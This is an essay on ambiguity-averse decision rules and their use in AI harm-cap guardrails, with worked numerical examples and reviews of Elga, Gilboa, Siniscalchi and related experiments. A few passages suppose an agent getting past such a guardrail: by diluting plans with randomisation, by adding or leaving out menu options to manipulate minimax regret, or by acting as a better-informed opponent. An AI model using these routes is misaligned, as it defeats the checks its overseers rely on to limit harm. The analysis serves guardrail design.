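At low strengths, the rule adds roughly θ/2 times the variance of the harm probabilities across the hypotheses. The variance here is 0.0112, so at θ = 1 the estimate is about 0.042 + 0.006. An act with a known 0.042 chance of harm has no such variance, so its estimate stays at 0.042 at every strength. Like the harm bound, the rule therefore distinguishes disagreement among hypotheses from known risk, but no single hypothesis determines its estimate.

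Klibanoff and colleagues designed the smooth model partly because the size of a maxmin chooser's credal set reflects both belief and caution. Suppose economists want to see how a contract should change when one party becomes more averse to ambiguity. If they enlarge that party's credal set, they may also be changing its beliefs. In the smooth model, they can change φ without changing the weights.

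This separation depends on observing bets about which hypothesis is right. *Ever since Ellsberg* points out that the utility function, φ and the weights restrict ordinary choices only jointly, and that none of them can be observed from those choices alone. Guardrails add a further difficulty, because some of the bets can never pay out. The "damage" and "record" hypotheses about the monitor predict the same data until the monitor fails, so nobody could settle a bet between them before then. Designers can still calculate the estimate from the posterior weights, but the second assumption then describes imaginary bets.

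### Charging for departures from the reference weights

Another family of rules keeps the worst case but makes extreme hypotheses expensive. Imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities to make an act look bad, and who pays a penalty for choosing implausible ones. The value of an act is

the lowest value, over all distributions p, of E_p[u(f)] + penalty(p).

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced these variational preferences in 2006. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. Bariletto and colleagues explain that variational preferences keep uncertainty aversion but weaken certainty independence, so the ranking of two acts may depend on how much of a constant act one mixes into both.

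Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier used a penalty based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Rules of this kind are called multiplier preferences. To apply the idea to the running example, let the opponent replace the posterior weights wᵢ by new weights qᵢ. The relative entropy is the sum of qᵢ · ln(qᵢ/wᵢ), and dividing it by θ gives the penalty. The harm estimate is the highest value of

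q₁ · 0.01 + q₂ · 0.04 + q₃ · 0.50 − (relative entropy)/θ.

Suppose θ = 10. If the opponent keeps the posterior weights, there is no penalty and the result is 0.042. Moving all the weight to h₃ raises the average to 0.50 but incurs a penalty of ln(20)/10 = 0.30, so the result is 0.20. The opponent does best with weights of about 0.09, 0.04 and 0.87. The average is then 0.436 and the penalty is 0.221, so the estimate is 0.215.

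This is exactly the estimate from the smooth rule at strength 10, and the two methods agree at every strength. The best weights are proportional to wᵢ · e^(θpᵢ), where pᵢ is the harm probability under hᵢ, and putting them into the formula gives the logarithm from the smooth model. Designers can therefore describe the calculation either as distaste for disagreement between the hypotheses or as distrust of the posterior weights. In the last section, each weight could differ from its posterior value by at most a factor of 3, which gave 0.17. An entropy penalty sets no fixed limit, but the penalty grows as the weights move further from the posterior.

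The penalty can violate certainty independence, which maxmin expected utility satisfies. At θ = 10, the act ranks level with a known 0.215 chance of harm. Mix each of them half and half with doing nothing, and the known chance falls to 0.107, but the estimate for the act falls to 0.050. The estimate falls further because putting weight on h₃ now adds less harm, while the penalty for doing so is unchanged. The diluted act therefore ranks above the diluted known risk, although certainty independence requires them to stay level. An agent that can submit randomised plans could get a risky act past this guardrail more easily than past one with a harm bound, which only halves when the plan is diluted by half.

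### When every hypothesis may be wrong

The result also depends on what the opponent can change. In the calculation above, the opponent only shifts weight between the three hypotheses, so the estimate can never exceed 0.50. Hansen and Sargent's opponent starts from a single model and can change the probability of any event, including harm itself. If that model is the posterior average, with a 0.042 chance of harm, the estimate at θ = 10 is

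ln(0.958 + 0.042 · e^10) / 10 = 0.683.

This is higher than under any of the hypotheses. Designers who use an entropy penalty to soften the worst case could end up with a rule harsher than the harm bound.

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) combine a set of models with this second kind of opponent. They distinguish structured models, which have some scientific or other substantive motivation, from unstructured ones, which serve only to test what happens if the structured models are slightly wrong. They call the unstructured models a protective belt and penalize each one according to its distance from the nearest structured model.

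With an entropy penalty, the rule takes a simple form. For each structured model with harm probability p, calculate

ln(1 − p + p · e^θ) / θ,

and take the highest result. In the running example h₃ supplies it. The estimate is 0.51 at θ = 0.1, 0.62 at θ = 1 and 0.93 at θ = 10. As θ falls towards 0 the fear of misspecification disappears, and the estimate falls to the harm bound of 0.50.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the same pair of relations as Gilboa and colleagues in their work on objective and subjective rationality, again joined by consistency and caution, but their objective relation already allows for errors in each model. They prove that, within their family of rules, someone who follows the structured models whenever these agree about two acts must be a maxmin chooser. On this account, a maxmin chooser is cautious about which model is right but trusts completely that the list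 of models is good enough. With an entropy penalty, a more fearful chooser still follows the models when they agree about simple bets, including bets on a yes-or-no harm.

That extra fear addresses a gap in the guardrail's guarantee, which requires the true hypothesis to be on the list. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two biased hypotheses, the harm bound could fall to 0.4 while the true probability of harm was 0.5. The misspecification rule with θ = 1 gives ln(0.6 + 0.4 · e) = 0.52, which is above the true probability. But at θ = 0.5 the estimate is only 0.46, so designers would have to know roughly how wrong their hypotheses are to choose θ.

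### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each act with the other options on the menu. Gulko and Leung define an act's regret in each state as the gap between its utility and the best utility available there. The rule picks the act with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose each hypothesis is a state and the only alternative to the running example's act is a known 0.30 chance of harm. The act's largest regret is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, under h₃, and the alternative's is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29, under h₁. Minimax regret therefore picks the act, whereas maxmin picks the alternative. Minimax regret switches to the alternative if the menu gains a third option with a 0.60 chance of harm under h₁ and h₂ and none under h₃, because the largest regrets become 0.50 for the act, 0.30 for the alternative and 0.59 for the new option. An agent that draws up the menu could therefore manipulate a guardrail of this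 kind by adding or leaving out options that nobody would choose.

### Comparing the rules

The next table applies the other rules to the running example. The third column is for a different act, which is harmless under h₁ and h₂. It gives the highest harm probability under h₃ at which the guardrail, with c = 0.05, would still accept that act.

| Rule | Harm estimate in the running example | Highest accepted harm probability under h₃ | Role of posterior weights | Numbers to choose besides c |
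| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior average | 0.042 | 1.00 | Count in full | None |
| Smooth rule, or entropy penalty on the weights, θ = 10 | 0.215 | 0.26 | Count, but less as θ rises | θ |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 0.353 | 0.07 | Select the set | κ and α |
| Harm bound | 0.50 | 0.05 | Select the set | κ |
| Misspecification rule, θ = 10 | 0.931 | 0.00003 | Select the set | κ and θ |

Only the harm bound and the misspecification rule keep the coverage guarantee. Alpha-maxmin and the smooth rule give estimates below the maximum, so they are too low if the most pessimistic hypothesis is true. Both still limit how far the true harm probability of an accepted act can exceed the threshold c, provided that the true hypothesis is in the set. For example, an alpha-maxmin estimate is never lower than α times the harm bound, so with c = 0.05 and α = 0.7, an accepted act has a true harm probability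 of at most about 0.071.

The smooth rule's estimate can fall below the true probability by at most ln(1/w)/θ, where w is the posterior weight of the true hypothesis. For a weight of 0.05 at θ = 10, this is 0.30. Designers could apply the rule to the plausible set, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. Every member then has a weight of at least κ, so adding ln(1/κ)/θ to the estimate restores the guarantee. In the running example this gives 0.215 + 0.322 = 0.537, which is more cautious than the harm bound. The corrected estimate is more cautious in every case, because the correction has to cover the most pessimistic hypothesis too, so the milder rule has no advantage for a designer who wants the full guarantee.

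The case for the smooth rule is stronger where designers doubt the cutoff. The rule can use the whole list of hypotheses, so no hypothesis drops out suddenly, and splitting one into identical copies doesn't change the result. It also still works under some errors that make the harm bound fail. Suppose a mistake in the prior cuts the posterior weight of h₃ in the running example from 0.05 to 0.005. At κ = 0.04, h₃ then leaves the plausible set, and a guardrail that uses the harm bound accepts the act. The smooth estimate at θ = 10 is 0.068, so a guardrail that uses it still refuses the act.

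Without a cutoff, however, the committee's problem returns. At θ = 10, a hypothesis that predicts certain harm can block an otherwise harmless act with a weight of only about 1 in 34,000, compared with about 3 in 100 at θ = 1. If the list of hypotheses is long, a θ high enough to protect against a neglected danger may therefore let far-fetched ones block nearly every act.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) favors alpha-maxmin because it requires choosing only a set and a weight, whereas the smooth and variational models also require a prior or a penalty function. That advantage disappears for a guardrail that already has posterior weights, because the smooth rule then needs θ in place of κ, while alpha-maxmin needs both α and κ.

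Designers could choose θ by considering a simple case. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses give an act harm probabilities of 0 and 0.10. A designer who thinks this is as bad as a known 0.051 chance of harm would set θ to about 1, and one who thinks it is as bad as a known 0.062 chance would set it to about 10. These values hold only for a harm as bad as the one in this case. If a disaster is ten times as bad, its utility is −10, and a θ of 10 has the same effect on its probability as a θ of 100 has here. The estimate for the running example then rises from 0.215 to 0.470. The exponential rule therefore comes closer to the worst case as the stakes grow, while alpha-maxmin gives 0.353 whatever the size of the harm.

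## Does the worst-case rule lead to bad choices even when nothing is learned?

Someone who follows the maxmin rule can turn down a guaranteed profit, even if they know every offer in advance and learn nothing between offers. Philosophers and economists have based several objections to the rule on such cases, and some of these also count against a cap on harm.

### Two bets with a sure profit

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers Sally bet A and, as soon as she has accepted or rejected it, offers her bet B. She knows from the start that she will be offered both, she learns nothing about H in the meantime, and each dollar is worth the same to her.

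Taking both bets yields $5 whatever the weather, while refusing both yields nothing. Elga therefore claims that a perfectly rational person takes at least one. He does not claim that Sally must take both, because she may reasonably prefer bet B alone if she is confident that it will rain.

If H has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and bet B when p is above 0.4, so anyone who assigns H a single probability wants at least one of them. Suppose Sally's credal set for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

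| Choice | Expected gain if p = 0.1 | Expected gain if p = 0.8 | Lowest expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A only | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

She declines both bets and forgoes the $5 if she applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately, but takes both if she applies it to the four combinations.

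Sally can also reach this result one bet at a time by thinking ahead. If she has taken bet A, declining bet B would leave her with a worst case of −$5, and taking it guarantees $5, so she will take it. If she has declined bet A, she will decline bet B too, because its worst case is −$7.50. So when she decides about bet A, she is choosing between $5 and nothing. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit refusing both bets, but in this case the rule permits that only if Sally values bet A as if bet B were not coming.

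People who maximise expected utility can also miss out on money if they judge bets in isolation. Suppose someone has $25, thinks H has a probability of one half, and has utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth. Either bet alone would leave them with $40 or $15, which they value the same as a certain $24.49. That is less than the $25 they already have, so they would refuse each bet. Elga excludes this case by assuming that every dollar has the same value, but it suggests that the mistake is ignoring the second bet rather than using several probabilities.

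Elga considers other ways to rescue imprecise probabilities. Sally might narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8 when she refuses bet A, and then accept bet B. But she would be changing her mind about the weather without evidence. Or she might keep her range and plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that once she has refused bet A, her position is the same as if nobody had offered it. She cares only about money, so refusing bet B cannot be irrational in one case and permissible in the other. Thinking ahead avoids this objection because it lets Sally refuse bet B in both cases and requires only that she not refuse bet A.

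Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend imprecise probabilities against Elga. They argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with such probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Thinking ahead helps Sally less if she is not sure that bet B will come. Suppose she thinks it will come with probability q. If she takes bet A and will take bet B when offered, her lowest expected gain is 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. She therefore takes bet A only if q is at least one half. If q is 0.2 and bet B arrives anyway, she will have turned down both bets and made nothing, while someone who had given H a probability of one half all along would have taken both and made $5. The worst-case rule has left her $5 worse off, though she has not refused a profit that she knew she could have.

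A guardrail that checks acts one at a time can make the same mistake. Suppose a tank has two valves, and leaving only one open for an hour may damage it. With only the left valve open, the probability of harm is 0.20 under h₁ and 0.01 under h₂. With only the right valve open, these probabilities are reversed. With both open, the probability is 0.01 under each hypothesis. If the threshold c is 0.05 and the guardrail evaluates the first step as if nothing follows it, it blocks the agent from opening either valve, though it would allow a plan to open both. To approve the first step on its own, the guardrail would have to rely on a prediction that the agent will take the second, and its designers may not want safety to depend on that prediction.

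Elga also objects to rules that give exact prices. If Sally evaluated bets by the midpoint of her range, she would pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. He finds it odd that evidence could be too vague to support a probability of 0.45 but precise enough to support a price of $45. The worst-case rule also gives exact prices, since Sally would buy the ticket for up to $10 and sell it for $80 or more. Elga allows that such rules may suit people who are not perfectly rational, and his argument does not apply to rules defended only on that basis. Designers of a guardrail can use this limited defense, since they want a safe limit rather than an account of ideal belief.

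### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a person can hedge a bet on the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose the color. The known urn offers no better chance of winning, so Raiffa saw no reason to prefer it.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three gaps in the coin-toss argument. Ellsberg did not let people choose the colour, and people may not stick to the colour the coin selects. The argument also assumes that people believe the toss removes the ambiguity, and whether they do may depend on when the coin is tossed.

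For an urn with between 40% and 60% red balls, a maxmin chooser who pictures the draw first values the toss at 0.5, and one who pictures the coin first values it at 0.4. Saito combines the two views with a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far a person believes that randomising removes the ambiguity. The toss is then worth

δ × 0.5 + (1 − δ) × 0.4.

At δ = 1 the person agrees with Raiffa, and at δ = 0 the coin is no help.

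The order of the coin toss and the draw would not matter to someone who was sure that the two were independent. But Oechssler and Roomets point out that in Savage's framework, a person may think the odds for each colour depend on the toss. In an urn of blue and yellow balls, blue might be unlikely after heads and yellow unlikely after tails, so betting on blue after heads and yellow after tails would not be a hedge. This suspicion makes some sense if the toss comes first, since someone could tamper with the urn before the draw, but much less if the ball is drawn before a fair coin is tossed.

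Experimenters have tested whether people hedge in this way and whether they care about the order. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016), in *Hedging and Ambiguity*, asked 178 subjects to choose one colour to bet on if a coin landed heads and one if it landed tails. Choosing different colours gave a known even chance of winning €5. Only about a third did so when the ball was drawn before the coin was tossed, although half would have done so by choosing at random. Changing the order made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about ambiguity-averse people, because each subject made only this decision and the experimenters did not measure attitudes to ambiguity separately.

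In *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, Dominiak and Schnedler found no positive association between disliking uncertainty and liking to randomise. Some of the subjects who disliked uncertainty seemed to dislike randomising too. These results are some evidence against the uncertainty aversion axiom as a description of how people choose.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether subjects hedge when the experiment's payment rule lets them. Experimenters often ask for several choices and pay for one at random, which can let subjects hedge as Raiffa's coin does. A subject who bets on red from the unknown bag in one question and on blue from it in another has an even chance of winning. Baillon and colleagues offered €10 for a win from the known bag and €10.20 for a win from the unknown one. About half of the subjects who made a single choice took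 the known bag. Among those who made several choices and were paid for one, 25 to 29 per cent took the known bag for both colours. It made no difference whether the random selection came before or after the draw.

Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as if they had combined their choices into a hedge. Some of the drop could instead come from how subjects were counted. The first group counted as averse after choosing the known bag once, but the others had to choose it twice, and people choosing at random would do that half as often. In a follow-up, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after subjects had decided, so that tossing an imaginary coin could not help. Subjects chose much as before, which suggests that they had not been using an imaginary coin in the original experiment.

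Perhaps few people hedge because few realise that they can. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested this by explaining the hedge to some subjects. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Subjects could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. Some had a fourth option, in which a coin tossed after the draws would choose between green and yellow. This gave a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever colour was drawn, so a maxmin chooser who had this option should not bet on white, which gave a 49 per cent chance.

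Some subjects watched one or two short videos before choosing. One video explained the hedge by going through each colour of ball in turn. The other went through each side of the coin and showed that, given either side, the chance of winning was unknown. Subjects without the fourth option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

| What subjects saw | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option | Chose the coin |
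| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No video | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% |
| Video for the hedge | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% |
| Both videos | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% |

After both videos, people were much less likely to bet on white if the experimenters would toss the coin for them and carry out the result. This fits the reply that people want to hedge but cannot commit themselves to following the toss. Kuzmics and colleagues take it as a sign that ambiguity aversion has some appeal on reflection. But they chose to compare the two groups only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent among those without the coin option could easily be due to chance. When the coin was clearly better, 23 per cent still chose white, which neither expected utility nor maxmin can explain.

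Raiffa is right that the known urn has no advantage for someone who can commit to the toss, and the maxmin rule gives the same answer. But his argument works only where such a hedge exists. The urn provides one because its two bets fail in opposite cases. The act in the running example is most dangerous under h₃, so a toss between it and another act removes the ambiguity only if the other act is correspondingly safer under h₃ and more dangerous under the rest. The toss creates a different kind of problem for a harm cap, because the guardrail can allow a toss between two acts that it would refuse individually.

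### Counting a model fully or not at all

The worst-case rule is also insensitive to most of what designers know. In the running example with κ = 0.04, the harm bound jumps to 0.50 as soon as the posterior weight of h₃ reaches 0.04. If that weight then increases to 0.90, while the other two weights keep the same ratio to each other, the bound stays at 0.50, although the posterior average rises from 0.037 to 0.45.

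The rule also does not reward making an act safer under any hypothesis except the worst. Suppose engineers redesign the act to be harmless under h₁ and h₂, but its harm probability under h₃ stays at 0.50. The posterior average falls by about 40 per cent, from 0.042 to 0.025. The harm bound does not change, so a maxmin chooser who cares only about harm is indifferent between the two designs. If the redesign costs anything, the chooser rejects it.

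A single hypothesis can prevent the worst-case rule from distinguishing between most acts. If a plausible hypothesis gives every available act a harm probability of 0.50, then all acts with a lower probability under the other hypotheses tie. For example, an act with a harm probability of 0.45 under h₁ and h₂ ranks the same as one that is harmless under both.

A chooser can use the posterior average to break ties between acts with the same harm bound. The engineers' redesign then counts as an improvement. But the average matters only when the bounds are exactly equal, so a difference of 0.001 under h₃ still outweighs any difference under h₁ and h₂. The smooth rule from the last section responds to every weight and every harm probability, but its estimate can fall below the true value.

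A defender can answer that the harm bound is a limit rather than a best estimate, so improvements under h₁ and h₂ are irrelevant to it as long as h₃ may be true. This is a good defense of the bound itself, but it does not show that people should choose between acts by comparing their bounds, as a maxmin chooser does.

A harm cap uses the limit only to accept or refuse acts, so the agent can consider average reward when choosing among the acceptable ones. But the sudden change at the cutoff affects a cap at least as much, since it can turn an acceptance into a refusal. A cap also ignores differences between harm bounds on the same side of c. When c = 0.05, it treats bounds of 0 and 0.049 alike, and it treats 0.06 and 0.90 alike. If one plausible hypothesis gives every act a harm probability of 0.50, a guardrail with this cap refuses them all, while a maxmin chooser with a tie-break can still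 pick the best act.

### Soares's case for a single prior

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares criticised the maxmin rule in a series of forum posts, including *Knightian uncertainty*. The posts grew out of a conversation with someone he calls Sir Percy, who said that he maximised his minimum expected utility and that no Bayesian could share his preferences. Soares had told him that what an uncertainty is called makes no difference, because people have to turn all their uncertainty into probabilities before they can act. Percy replied that this is true only for someone who wants to maximise expected gains.

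Soares describes expected utility maximisers who behave as Percy wants to, so Bayesians can avoid ambiguity after all. Two of them are Cautious Caul and Paranoid Perry, who assumes that ambiguity will resolve itself against him. Soares finds both characters unnatural and their priors strange. He argues that they are strange because the maxmin rule is itself strange, not because he has forced Bayesian theory to imitate something it was not made for. He rejects the rule for the same reasons that he rejects Perry and Caul.

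To match Sally's choices on Elga's bets, Perry would need the strange belief that the chance of rain depends on which bet he is offered. Sally declines bet A when it is offered alone, as would a Bayesian who thought H had a probability of at least 0.6. She also declines bet B when it is offered alone, as would a Bayesian who put H at 0.4 or less.

Within a single decision problem, a Bayesian can imitate an ambiguity-averse person without changing priors. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a result, based on a theorem of Wald's, that applies to people who can randomise and commit to the outcome. If such a person's choices fit one of the standard theories of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin, they also fit expected utility with some prior. For instance, when Sally chooses among all four combinations of Elga's bets, she takes both bets, as would a Bayesian who gave H a probability of one half. The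 imitation becomes odd when the options change and the prior has to change with them.

Soares prefers to keep one prior and explain caution by ordinary risk aversion. He also accepts that refusing bets offered by other people is a decent habit. Risk aversion explains some cautious behaviour, such as why a person with $25 would refuse either of Elga's bets alone. But it doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices or a guardrail that blocks an act because the hypotheses imply different things about it.

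A maxmin chooser can also reject the last step. Sally does not believe that the weather responds to the bets. She declines each one because she does not know the probability and wants to avoid an expected loss whatever that probability is. Perry's beliefs would lead to the same choices, but they are not her reasons, so she need not defend them. To answer Soares's argument, she still has to explain why she acts as if the world were hostile when she does not think it is.

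Perry's assumption may not be so strange for a guardrail, because the agent choosing the acts may be the kind of better-informed opponent that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe. Soares's objection therefore counts most against a cap on the worst case when there is no such opponent.

### When any prior would be arbitrary

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the most direct defence of breaking those axioms. Its example is a public lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Before the lecture, you have no idea what either word means, and they could refer to enzymes or grammatical structures. A Bayesian must still assign a probability to all cydophines being abordites. One half seems neutral, but you could also give equal chances to the four ways the classes might be related (either contains the other, they are entirely separate,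 or they are logically independent), which produces a different answer. Any number is consistent with the axioms, and Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick one and act on it.

Gilboa and colleagues give two cases with higher stakes. In the first, a health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can also kill, and nobody knows either probability. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and she will have to face their parents. In the second, a government is considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree. If war is the better choice at a probability of 90 per cent and peace at 20 per cent, Gilboa and colleagues do not think the government can defend going to war by choosing 90 per cent and treating it as known.

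Gilboa and colleagues base their argument on a wider view of rationality. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they put no limit on what that person believes. Someone who gives zero probability to smoking being dangerous can satisfy every axiom and will never change their mind. In the authors' view, rationality therefore also requires beliefs that fit the evidence and, by a higher standard, beliefs that the evidence justifies. When evidence is scarce, nobody may be able to satisfy the axioms and also justify their beliefs. The authors see two common responses: keeping to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, or judging by the worst case. They call neither perfectly rational, since a default favours the status quo and the maxmin rule violates the sure-thing principle, and claim only that these can be less irrational than inventing a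 prior.

They also think the sure-thing principle is less compelling in some problems than in others. In the three-colour problem, the principle concerns what happens if the ball is yellow, which anyone can check after the draw. Applying it to the two-urn problem requires defining four states, each specifying a draw from both urns, and then considering an event such as "black from the known urn and red from the other, or the reverse". A person who bets on one urn sees only that draw and never learns whether this event occurred. Also, only four of the 16 conceivable acts on these states are on offer. A decision about war has the same structure, because nobody finds out what the other option would have led to. So does a guardrail's decision, because nobody observes what a refused act would have done.

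Gilboa and colleagues disagree with Elga more about whether an arbitrary choice is a fault than about evidence. Elga holds that a rational person has exact probabilities, but he allows that the same evidence may permit several different ones. On his view, the official may adopt any of them. Gilboa and colleagues would answer that she could then give no reason to a parent who asked why she had not adopted another.

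The worst-case rule gives the official only a partial answer. Suppose the experts agree that leaving out the vaccine would lead to between 10 and 30 deaths, and including it to between 1 and 31. The rule favours leaving it out, because the worst case is then 30 deaths instead of 31. A parent can fairly ask why the second range ends at 31 and not at 29, which would reverse the decision. The official has replaced an arbitrary prior with end points that may be just as hard to justify. She is better off only if the decision stays the same for every range the experts would accept.

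The defence also fits the guardrail less well than it fits the official. The guardrail already needs a prior to work out the plausible set, so its designers cannot say that they refuse to invent one, though they can say that they rely on it for less. A cap also combines both approaches that Gilboa and colleagues describe, worst-case evaluation and a default, which here is refusal. It therefore has the weaknesses of both, including the danger that refusing will sometimes do more harm than the act. Its designers must also justify the threshold c, which a maxmin chooser does not need.

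## How does new evidence make a worst-case chooser abandon its own plan?

In Elga's bets and Raiffa's coin toss, the chooser learns nothing between decisions. When evidence arrives, someone with a credal set has to update the whole set. The usual method is prior-by-prior updating, which uses Bayes' rule to update every distribution in the set and keeps them all. A maxmin chooser who updates this way can make a plan, receive news they knew might come, and then no longer want to follow the plan.

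### A plan that fails halfway

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show this with the three-colour urn, in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi's 2009 reply to them, redraws the example as a decision tree. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the chooser wins 10. If it isn't, the chooser learns this and then bets on black or red, again for a prize of 10.

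Before the draw, a plan to bet on red amounts to a bet on red or yellow, and a plan to bet on black amounts to a bet on black or yellow. The chooser therefore plans to bet on red. Now suppose the chooser learns that the ball is not yellow. If r was the probability of red, the updated probability of black is (1/3)/(1/3 + r), which lies between 1/3 and 1 because r can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff before the draw | Lowest expected payoff once the ball is not yellow |
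| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on red | 6.67 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The chooser now prefers black. Someone with a single distribution from the set would never switch. If r is above 1/3, red is the better bet both before and after the news, and if r is below 1/3, black is. The maxmin chooser switches because a different distribution becomes the worst one. Before the draw, a shortage of red balls did not hurt the bet, because it meant more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, the worst distribution for a bet on red is the one with the fewest red balls.

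The chooser also switches with the narrower range from before, 36 to 44 red balls out of 120. Red is still the better plan at the start, but after the news its lowest value is 36/76 of the prize, or 4.74, while black's is 40/84, or 4.76.

### Three ways to respond

A naive chooser picks the best plan without expecting to change it. Suppose this chooser can take the bet on black or yellow for free, or pay 0.10 to wait and choose between black and red after hearing whether the ball is yellow. Waiting seems worthwhile, because the plan to bet on red has a worst case of 6.57. But if the ball isn't yellow, the chooser bets on black instead. The chooser then ends up with 9.90 if the ball is black or yellow and −0.10 if it is red, which is 0.10 less in every state than the free bet. A naive chooser would pay almost 3.33 for the option to bet on red, and then bet on black. Siniscalchi agrees with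 Al-Najjar and Weinstein that this behaviour is irrational.

A chooser with foresight predicts the switch and plans around it. Suppose yellow pays 10 in any case, and the chooser can bet either before or after learning whether the ball is yellow. The chooser would bet on red before the news, with a worst case of 6.67, but on black after it, with a worst case of 3.33. The chooser therefore turns down free information, and would pay up to 3.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this information aversion and compare it to a statistician who decides not to look at all the available data. Expected utility maximisers never have a reason to turn down free information. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that such information is always worth having before a final decision, because a person with a single prior can at worst ignore it.

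The chooser can also stick to the plan despite now preferring black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the drawback of this with a fee, S, that the chooser can pay before the draw to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. With S = 3, the four plans have these values.

| Pay the fee? | Bet if the ball is not yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Red | 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 |
| Yes | Black | 3.33 − 3 = 0.33 |
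| No | Black | 3.33 |
| No | Red | 0 |

The best plan is to pay and bet on red if the fee is below 3.33, and to keep the money and bet on black if it is above 3.33. Suppose two people stick to their plans, one having paid a fee of 3 and the other having declined to pay a fee of 4. Both learn that the ball is not yellow. They now have the same information and the same choice between 10 on black and 10 on red, and the first person can't recover the fee. Yet the first bets on red and the second on black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this embarrassing because economics teachers spend a lot of effort persuading students to ignore sunk costs.

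Siniscalchi notes that the fee only determines which plan is best at the start. The same pattern appears without a fee when yellow pays 10 in one tree and nothing in the other. The two people bet differently because of a prize that neither can still win. So it is a little unfair to mention sunk costs, but it is still hard to see why that prize should matter. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings about this response.

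Foresight avoids the sunk cost but leads to an odd result here. The chooser knows they will bet on black, and the worst case for that bet is an urn with no yellow balls. They will therefore refuse to pay even one cent for a prize of 10 on yellow, although two thirds of the balls may be yellow.

### Why every version of Ellsberg's choices has this problem

The person who sticks to the plan violates consequentialism, which in dynamic choice means choosing at each point only by what can still happen. The preferences of the naive and foresighted choosers violate dynamic consistency, which means still preferring, at each later point, the plan that was judged best at the start.

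Nobody who makes Ellsberg's choices can be a consequentialist and also keep to every plan. Those choices imply a plan to bet on black in the tree where yellow pays nothing, and on red in the tree where yellow pays 10. But once the chooser learns that the ball is not yellow, the two trees offer the same choice. A consequentialist then makes the same bet in both and so abandons one of the plans, while someone who keeps to both plans makes different bets in identical situations.

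This argument doesn't depend on the maxmin rule or on how the chooser updates, so it also covers the milder rules whenever they allow Ellsberg's choices. Changing the credal set may only move the conflict to the other tree. If the set allows 39 to 44 red balls out of 120, the chooser keeps to the plan when yellow pays 10, because after the news red is worth 4.94 and black 4.76. But when yellow pays nothing, the chooser plans to bet on black, which is worth 3.33 while red is worth 3.25, and switches to red after the news.

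An expected-utility maximizer doesn't abandon its plan this way because its preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle. Savage defined preference between two acts after learning an event E by giving both acts the same payoffs outside E and comparing them by the original ranking. This works only if the result is the same whatever those shared payoffs are, which is what the sure-thing principle requires. For someone who makes Ellsberg's choices, the method ranks black above red if yellow pays 0, but red above black if yellow pays 10.

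Siniscalchi cites the general result that, if people judge a plan only by the outcomes it yields in each state, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle and Savage's updating rule. A theorist can therefore have only two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and full freedom to describe attitudes to ambiguity. Some theorists restrict the credal sets or the decision trees to keep all three partly.

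### The exchange of 2009

The critique and Siniscalchi's reply appeared in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* on ambiguity aversion. In the published version of the critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Siniscalchi replies that turning down information does not show a dislike of it. The chooser bets before the news arrives, with less information, in order to commit to the bet they now think best. If they could bind themselves to any plan, information could never hurt them, because they could plan to ignore it.

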